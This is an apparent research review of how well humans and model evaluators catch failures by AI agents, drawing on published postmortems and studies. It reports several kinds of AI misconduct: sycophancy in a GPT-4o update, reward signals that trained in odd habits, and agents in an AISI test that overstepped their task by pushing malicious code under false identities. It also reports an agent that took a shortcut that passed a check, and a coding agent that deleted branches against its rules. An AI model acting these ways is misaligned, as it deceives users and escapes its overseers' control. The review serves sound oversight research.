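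Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than on the tests.

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they did not solve the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written. A test runs the program on inputs somebody chose in advance and checks the results, so a change can pass by handling the reported case without fixing the underlying fault, or while breaking something no test covers. Tests also can't show whether the code duplicates an existing function or whether the next developer will understand it. Maintainers notice these things because they know the rest of the project and will have to look after the code.

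METR's figure probably doesn't describe current agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The tests have also lost credibility since the study. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and OpenAI has warned that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers write them to check one specific change. Overly strict tests would reject good code, but METR found this on only one of the 27 issues it checked.

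These were tests rather than model evaluators, and a model could also read the code and comment on its style. A team can also write down much of what maintainers know. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a Cognition coding benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers defined what they would merge into their own projects. The benchmark grades agents with rubrics as well as tests. This took over 40 hours per task, equal to a month of the refund manager's reading time. That may be worthwhile for a benchmark or work that recurs often, but most organisations will not do it for every task.

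### Tasks where evaluators match people

On some tasks, a model evaluator agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judged whether chatbot responses showed particular kinds of undesirable behaviour. The model agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement among the people.

A model evaluator can agree with an expert about as well as two experts agree with each other, yet often miss the answers both experts chose. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a model and two experts classify how chatbots responded when users disagreed with them. The hardest question had four possible labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 between the model and an expert and 0.54 between the two experts. But when both experts chose the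 same label, the model chose it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four labels into two raised this to 85.2%, so most of the errors involved fine distinctions. On the other questions, the model matched the experts' shared label between 84% and 96% of the time.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found that how well models agreed with human markers depended strongly on the task. They had five models mark physics work that people had already marked, and used rank correlation to measure how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

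On 1,151 school and textbook questions, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 without the official solution and from 0.82 to 0.89 with it. On scientific plots, they ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. The best model's marks for the plots differed from the human marks by an average of 4.2 out of 70, within the range of differences between the human markers (2.4 to 5.2). GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers to the school and textbook questions, so those results may not apply to students' work.

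The models relied heavily on the official solution, even when it was wrong. When the researchers replaced it with a false one, the average error of the models' combined marks rose to 32% of the available marks, compared with 13% when they had no solution. Likewise, if the evaluator at the refund desk received an outdated policy document, it might fail agents for applying the current policy.

Evaluators can appear to beat people. One set of work in the rubric-judge comparison was answers to questions from an online forum. The three language models gave the same grade as the human average 65% to 72% of the time, while individual human raters matched the average of the other raters only 55% of the time. But a simple rule that looked only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68% of the time. The scores don't show whether the models were judging quality or picking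 up on the same difference in style that influenced the human grades.

### When human graders disagree

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All of them received the same question, reference answer and official grading rules. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The examiners' alpha was 0.36, while three leading models reached 0.77.

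The whole difference in agreement between the examiners and the models came from the five answers to one question, so it doesn't necessarily mean the models were better graders. On the ten answers to the other two questions, the examiners agreed with each other as well as the models did, with an alpha of 0.75 for each group. In three of the five answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case, and the rules didn't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

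On those three answers, 22 of the 26 models graded in or near the range of the two more generous examiners. Three gave marks between the two positions, and one came close to the strict examiner but didn't match that examiner consistently. The models' high agreement therefore reflected a shared preference for one of two defensible readings. A team that chose the evaluator closest to the average examiner would select for that preference and would probably never learn that the other reading existed. The study covers only 15 answers and one disputed rule, so it can't show how often this happens.

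Human markers can disagree much more than this. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, five experienced markers graded the same physics essays and barely agreed on which were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.054. The models didn't match the human ranking either. However, showing the models example essays with their marks cut the average error of their combined marks from 13.4 to 3.2 out of 100, while two human markers differed by 6.8 on average. The models were still no better at telling a good essay from a bad one, so they had apparently learned what mark an essay usually gets.

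### Why a human label is not automatically the truth

Most of these studies treat a human grade, or label, as the right answer, so how good an evaluator looks can depend on which humans the researchers asked. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news article summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The same model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

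Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so they were not answering at random. Their ratings varied with the article being summarised but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so the crowdworkers seem to have been rating something different from what the experts rated. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. Agreement among people, like agreement among models, therefore doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

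Labels can also depend on unwritten conventions. In the rubric-judge comparison, most of the models graded learners' essays more harshly than the human raters did, possibly because the raters were comparing each essay with other learners' work. Rounding also mattered, because nearly half of the essay grades fell exactly between two levels. The Decider looked almost half a level too harsh when the researchers rounded these grades up, and almost exactly right when they rounded them down.

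Reviewers may also be influenced by who did the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked software reviewers how willing they were to accept changes that had passed automated tests. For changes that reorganise existing code, 146 reviewers were less willing to accept an AI-written change than a human-written one, and 21 were more willing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had rejected some changes only because they looked AI-written, and had rejected most without giving a reason. METR avoided this problem by hiding the source from reviewers.

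People can also be too lenient. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged some AI-written changes that triggered new security warnings, with no visible discussion of the warnings.

Human labels can still be strong evidence, as with the physicians' unanimous verdicts or a maintainer's report that a change breaks other code, which anyone can check. But when a manager and an evaluator disagree about a refund, the manager shouldn't automatically record the disagreement as an evaluator error. The manager may have misread the policy, or the policy may not settle the case.

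### Grading items and noticing patterns

All of these studies test graders on one item at a time. None of the graders had to read a batch of failures and work out what they had in common, which is the manager's job in pattern review. A person who grades single runs no better than a model might still notice that fifty wrongful refusals all involve late deliveries, and an expert who grades each run correctly might miss the pattern.

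After the marking was finished, Yeadon and colleagues collected the school and textbook questions on which all five models agreed with each other but contradicted the human mark. Without the official solution, the models had all given full marks to 13 answers that deserved none. One of these answers, a calculation of the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool, left out atmospheric pressure. In all 13 cases, the models had accepted plausible-looking numbers without checking the calculation. They had also given no marks to 9 answers that deserved full marks, often because they rejected reasonable estimates or small rounding differences.

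The two causes needed different remedies. Giving the models the official solution reduced the first kind of error from 13 to 2, but the second kind rose from 9 to 12, perhaps because the models then expected a closer match. The overall error rate fell, so someone who looked only at that number would have missed the second problem.

The researchers had human marks for all 1,151 answers, so they knew which ones to read, but a manager at the refund desk has no such marks.

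## Have people caught failures that automated evaluation passed?

AI companies have published several accounts of failures that their automated checks missed but people noticed. In most cases, those people were users or outside experts rather than a manager reading traces, so the accounts support the case for a human manager only indirectly.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

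OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the release. Offline evaluations scored the model on test questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations tested mainly for harm that a malicious user could do. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how much they used it. Staff with long experience of designing models also spent time talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check".

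The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that feeling alone, and it chose to release it. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

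The testers sensed the failure, but according to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A report that a model "feels off" is hard to act on because no one can count how often it happens or write a test for it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, did include a standard against sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy.

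The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway because its users came back more often. In both accounts, people raised a concern and the company overrode it, but the accounts differ on whether those people had identified the failure. OpenAI knew firsthand what its testers had said, but it also had a reason to describe the warning as vague.

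OpenAI believes that other human feedback contributed to the sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's A/B tests also use thumbs ratings, so they partly measured what the model had been trained to optimize. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone rating a single reply may enjoy praise that would harm them if it continued for weeks.

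OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behavioural problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. Whether that is a good rule depends on how often testers object to updates that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI does not report. Suppose 10 updates in 100 are bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. The company would then hold back 8 bad updates and 27 good ones, or more than three good updates for every bad one. That could still be worthwhile if holding back an update meant another week of testing, given that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

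### Complaints about Claude

Anthropic has published two postmortems on periods when Claude's answers got worse. In both cases, users reported the problem before the company's evaluations detected it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs from August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16%. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others got none. The other two bugs interfered with how the model chose each word, and one could put Thai characters in the middle of an English reply.

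Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Users were therefore weeks ahead of the evaluations, but their early complaints were weak evidence, and some may have had other causes. Engineers couldn't easily check the complaints by reading conversations, because Anthropic's privacy controls restrict access to conversations that users haven't reported. The complaints became more useful once the engineers knew what to look for. After finding the third bug in one model, they noticed that complaints about Claude Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug,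 and they reversed the change there too.

The second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns the company's coding agent in March and April 2026. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first did not reproduce the problems, either in its evaluations or through its staff's own use of the product. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. The company eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes, and its evaluations had failed in a different way for each one.

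On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the agent did by default, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. The evaluations had correctly shown that the change made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Anthropic thought this was a good trade, but users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. The evaluations could not measure how much the worse results would matter to users.

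On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to save users money. The program was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed several human code reviews, as well as automated reviews, tests and use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

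On 16 April, after weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance, Anthropic told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the agent's instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. An automated evaluation could therefore detect this failure, but Anthropic had not run that evaluation before the release.

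Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending in specific, reproducible examples. These users were likely to notice the failures because programmers who work with an agent every day know when it starts forgetting things. A customer of the refund desk may deal with it once a year and not know that a refusal was wrong. Each Claude user saw only their own sessions, so someone at Anthropic had to combine their reports to find a pattern. A refund manager could do similar work by reading complaints alongside traces.

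### A verbal habit that training rewarded

People can also notice a pattern even when each instance is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI says the habit did not show up as a drop in any evaluation score.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not look further until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed the words much more often.

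A second analysis found that 66.7% of the goblin mentions came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, although it produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare model outputs from training. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned a goblin or gremlin. The mentions had then spread to answers outside that personality.

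An evaluator that graded one reply at a time would have had little reason to mark a reply down for mentioning a goblin once. More importantly, part of OpenAI's own scoring was causing the problem, so higher scores didn't show that the model was behaving well. People first suspected a problem, and software did most of the investigation after that. Unlike the GPT-4o testers, the safety researcher could name exactly what seemed odd, and a word count could then confirm it.

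OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal from training. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately.

### Tests that rejected correct code

In another case, people found a fault in the evaluator rather than in the agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark used in METR's study. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

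The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way that the problem description did not specify. One test, for instance, relied on a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26 problems the tests checked for features that nobody had requested, and the other 7 had various faults. The flawed problems make up at least 16.4% of the benchmark, since OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362.

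Some successes were suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from three companies, and each model could reproduce original solutions or problem details for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

Human reviewers caught these flaws, but earlier human reviewers had missed them. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove ones with such flaws. The later review had more people on each problem and, perhaps more usefully, a record of repeated failures that reviewers could use to decide where to look.

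OpenAI's audit started from failures, however, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient. The maintainers in the METR study started from code that had passed, and they found tests that were too lenient. METR rarely found good code that the tests had rejected, but it was answering a different question from OpenAI's. METR asked whether particular rejected solutions were good enough to accept, while OpenAI asked whether the tests for some of the hardest problems could reject a good solution.

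The replacement benchmark had similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the earlier recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken. The engineers named tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

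The engineers may have caught flaws that the agents missed, or they may have been too quick to call a task broken. OpenAI had no answer key to determine which. Both groups reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so we can't tell from the audit what they would have found in the other 445.

### One refusal by a maintainer

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a failure that could have had more serious consequences. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, several AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code.

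The maintainer caught one problem but did not find a pattern. Their role was a form of action approval, with the authority to reject one change but no access to the agent's other activity. The refusal also doesn't show that a person outperformed a model evaluator, because AISI had no system designed to watch the test as it ran.

AISI was alerted by its general security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and not by the refusal. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then searched all 122 runs, using automated transcript scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. One agent had left public messages that later agents found and used, so part of the failure came from interaction between agents.

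AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### Failures that software found first

The AISI alert is one example of automated monitoring detecting a problem before the people responsible did. Anthropic's postmortem on its coding agent may contain another. After finding the bug that deleted the agent's reasoning, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes again. With Claude Opus 4.7 and access to all the related code, the reviewer found the bug that several people had missed, but with the older Opus 4.6 it did not.

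Anthropic already knew that these changes contained a bug, and it does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. But the reviewer would normally examine every change before release, so the newer model might well have prevented this failure.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) is a stronger counter-case because the models looked for patterns that were not specified in advance. OpenAI had reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this. They then grouped the failures by theme.

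Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec. The models also reproduced known differences between versions of ChatGPT, such as GPT-5's less casual tone. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it, though each offer would have been harmless by itself.

This method uses models to look for patterns across millions of conversations. Sheahan also reports that the models found some failures that users seemed not to notice, but doesn't say how many. In five of the seven published examples, the user had complained or shown frustration with ChatGPT, so the models were often picking up problems that users had already signaled. At the refund desk, the method would probably work well when customers get angry but badly when they politely accept a wrongful refusal.

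More capable models detected failures more accurately. When OpenAI compared three models' judgments with labels from human experts, GPT-5 did best, followed by o3 and then o1. Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year earlier, was not capable enough for the task. Current models may therefore catch problems that only people noticed in older cases.

### Why case reports cannot show how often this happens

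These cases show that people sometimes notice failures that automated evaluation has passed. They can't show how often, because failures that nobody notices go unreported. Suppose two companies each report five failures that people caught after the evaluator missed them. If the evaluator missed six failures at the first company and 50 at the second, people would have caught 83% at the first and 10% at the second, but the published record would look the same.

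Other gaps in the published record distort the comparison between people and software. Companies have little reason to write a postmortem when an automated test stops a bad update before release, so published cases probably understate how well automated evaluation works. Companies also seldom write about complaints that turned out to be unfounded, which makes human reports look more reliable than they are.

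Most of the cases come from companies with very large numbers of users, any of whom might notice a problem and complain. The refund desk has far fewer customers who might do so. Users can also only report problems they can see. Flattery and forgetfulness are easy to notice, but the refund desk's customers can't see that any employee can open their passport photographs.

To estimate how often failures occur, researchers have to choose what to examine before they know where the failures are, as METR did in its study of maintainers. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a similar method for unreleased models. The researchers replay real conversations using the new model, examine its responses for unfamiliar failures, and estimate how common each kind of misbehaviour will be after release. They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4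 they made their predictions without seeing the outcomes. The estimates were more accurate than those based on conversations selected to provoke failures. But the method can count only failures that the people or models examining the responses recognise.

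## How often do human reviewers miss failures?

Researchers usually measure how often people miss failures by planting them, so that they know where the failures are. In the most informative study of people overseeing an agent, participants missed more than half of the planted defects and were usually confident that their work was correct.

### A coding agent with planted defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to write software with an AI coding agent. Each person did two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another and failed visibly on the third. Code with a silent defect passed the task's automated checks. Code with a visible failure did not, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality.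 Before handing in the work, they could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). After the researchers showed them how their three solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second round. Over both rounds they missed 43 of 71 defects (61%), well above the 46% break-even miss rate in the earlier worked example. But the automated checks had missed all 71, so the 28 fixes were still an improvement over the checks alone.

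Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed after they saw their first-round results, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. Time spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

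Success also depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| Build attendance lists | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Build a queue from a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
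| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

With a different six defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60%. The participants were aged 19 to 35, most rated their Python as intermediate, and they were working on exercises rather than software they would have to maintain. One said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Professionals might do better on their own code. But they might also do worse, because people tend to check less when faults are rare, and four of the six tasks began with faulty code, a much higher rate than most working agents produce.

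*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 86 Python programmers. The programmers judged short AI-written statements about what a function's output should satisfy. They recognised 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the statements, so newer models may make different and possibly subtler mistakes.

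### Checks that could not have found the fault

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rarely accepted code without looking at it. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, they did more than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the logs to find out why the extra checking so often missed the defect.

In 23 tasks, participants did generic extra checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another 40, they examined a risk specific to the task. They chose the wrong risk in 5 of those 40 and produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in the other 35. In 5 of the 35, they saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in 4 more they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. They fixed the defect in the remaining 26, and fixed two other defects without a targeted test.

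A generic check can miss a fault that a diagnostic check would catch, as with the code that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the fault. A diagnostic check would use a member with one approved charge and an equal refund, where any total other than zero is wrong. To think of that test, a person has to ask how the code might be wrong.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many respondents reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources. The survey could not establish whether those checks would have exposed a mistake, so such reports tell us little about how often reviewers miss failures.

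Even a careful reviewer can miss a failure by testing the wrong thing. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, describes a developer who wrote rules forbidding Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, from deleting branches of a project. When the developer asked the tool to list its rules, it showed 14 as active. The agent still deleted a branch, twice, because the software had loaded the rules but did not enforce them for that kind of command. The list showed only that the rules existed. To test whether they worked, the developer could have told the agent to delete a worthless branch.

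Developers often use such substitutes on purpose. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. These developers rarely watched agents live and mostly reviewed the finished work. They relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
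- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer ran the same prompt on two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar, but agents that make the same error also give similar answers.

The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because nobody can read everything an agent writes. That seems fair, though one developer reported reading and approving every line because colleagues would ask exactly what the code did. Of the 17 people interviewed, 12 worked at the same company as the researchers and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Interviews also can't show how many faults each shortcut let through.

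For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a biology laboratory team that was testing agents on routine scientific work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's. The result fell within the benchmark's tolerance, so the automated check passed it. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its result. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

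### Why attention falls when an agent usually succeeds

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described inspecting the AI's work at first, then no longer thinking about it once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Checking less is partly sensible, since checking takes time and effort. It becomes automation complacency when people monitor a reliable system so little that they miss its failures.

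In a classic 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system, much simpler than AI agents, for failures. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied.

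A manager who sets aside time to read traces may therefore do better than one who reads them between other jobs. But undivided attention probably isn't enough. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* worked on one task at a time and still missed most silent defects, perhaps because those defects took reasoning to find. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when it is wrong.

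Reviewers are more likely to miss faults when they are rare, both because reviewers tire and because they come to expect fewer errors. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* explains that research going back to Norman Mackworth's work in the 1940s has found that people get worse at noticing infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch. It also reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in an earlier experiment detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand.

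*Looks Fine to Me* gives some evidence of the same effect with an AI agent. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). A single correct task seems to have been enough to make people relax. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and one more fix would have doubled it. People who met the silent defect before any visible failure in that round fixed it 39% of the time, so seeing a failure first may have helped only a little. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

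The refund desk's manager would go much longer between failures. Suppose, as before, that 50 of the 9,550 runs the evaluator passes each week are failures, or one in 191. A manager who reads 120 randomly chosen passed runs a week will come across a failure about once every 11 days. If the manager recognises 39% of the failures, they will catch one about every four weeks. If that rate drops to 9% after a run of good work, they will catch one about every four months. These detection rates come from a different task, so the intervals are only illustrative, but a manager who finds no failures for a month could easily conclude that the evaluator isn't missing any.

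AI reviewers can show a similar weakness. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a Claude model check AI-written drafts, about 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the researchers told the model that only 3% did, it looked up 7.2 fewer figures on average. An organisation can correct this by requiring the model to make a fixed number of lookups, though it is harder to require the same care of a person who has already reviewed many traces. With one lookup, the model caught 32% of the planted errors, and with nine it caught all of them.

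### Does working with agents weaken the overseer?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Programming skill seems to have mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference.

This is worrying if people lose those skills by handing the work over. Lisanne Bainbridge argued that they do in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial automation. When automation takes over the routine work, operators get less practice, yet they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge didn't test this in an experiment, and the evidence for AI agents is still thin. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but the paper's experiment didn't test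 whether using agents makes people worse at coding.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument and blame the way companies design agents. In their account, the problem develops in four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than its user can understand them.
2. The user is trying to get a job done while also supervising the agent. It keeps asking for approval, so the user starts approving without much thought.
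3. As the agent does more of the work, the user gets less practice at it and becomes a worse judge of it.
4. Developers may treat the user's approvals as signs of success and train the next version on them. Agents could then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny.

The first two steps fit the interviews and what is known about approval requests. The third is plausible, but much of the direct evidence comes from people's own reports or from other uses of AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth as a potential feedback loop rather than one they have observed. Samir Passi, one of Mitchell's co-authors, also co-wrote the interview study and the laboratory study, so the three works are not fully independent.

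One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan of many steps while an agent carries it out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people improved from 27.8% to 51.4% within a single session, which gives the objection some support. But they had just seen their own mistakes, which users of a real agent often don't. Critics could also say that better displays will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better displays are needed but argue that they can't, on their own, fully make up for fatigue from long sessions of approving actions, or for a user who lacks the skills to supervise the system.

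Their argument applies more directly to someone approving actions than to the refund manager, who reads traces after the work is finished and can take time over each one. The loss of skill could still matter. A successor who has supervised agents but never handled refunds by hand may not know that parcels often arrive two weeks after the order, and so may not be suspicious when an agent counts from the order date. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, which at the refund desk could mean handling a few requests a week.

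### Remedies that researchers have tested

A better display of an agent's trace can save reviewers time without making them better at detecting failures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps beside screenshots.

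In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes that process easy to follow but doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step properly.

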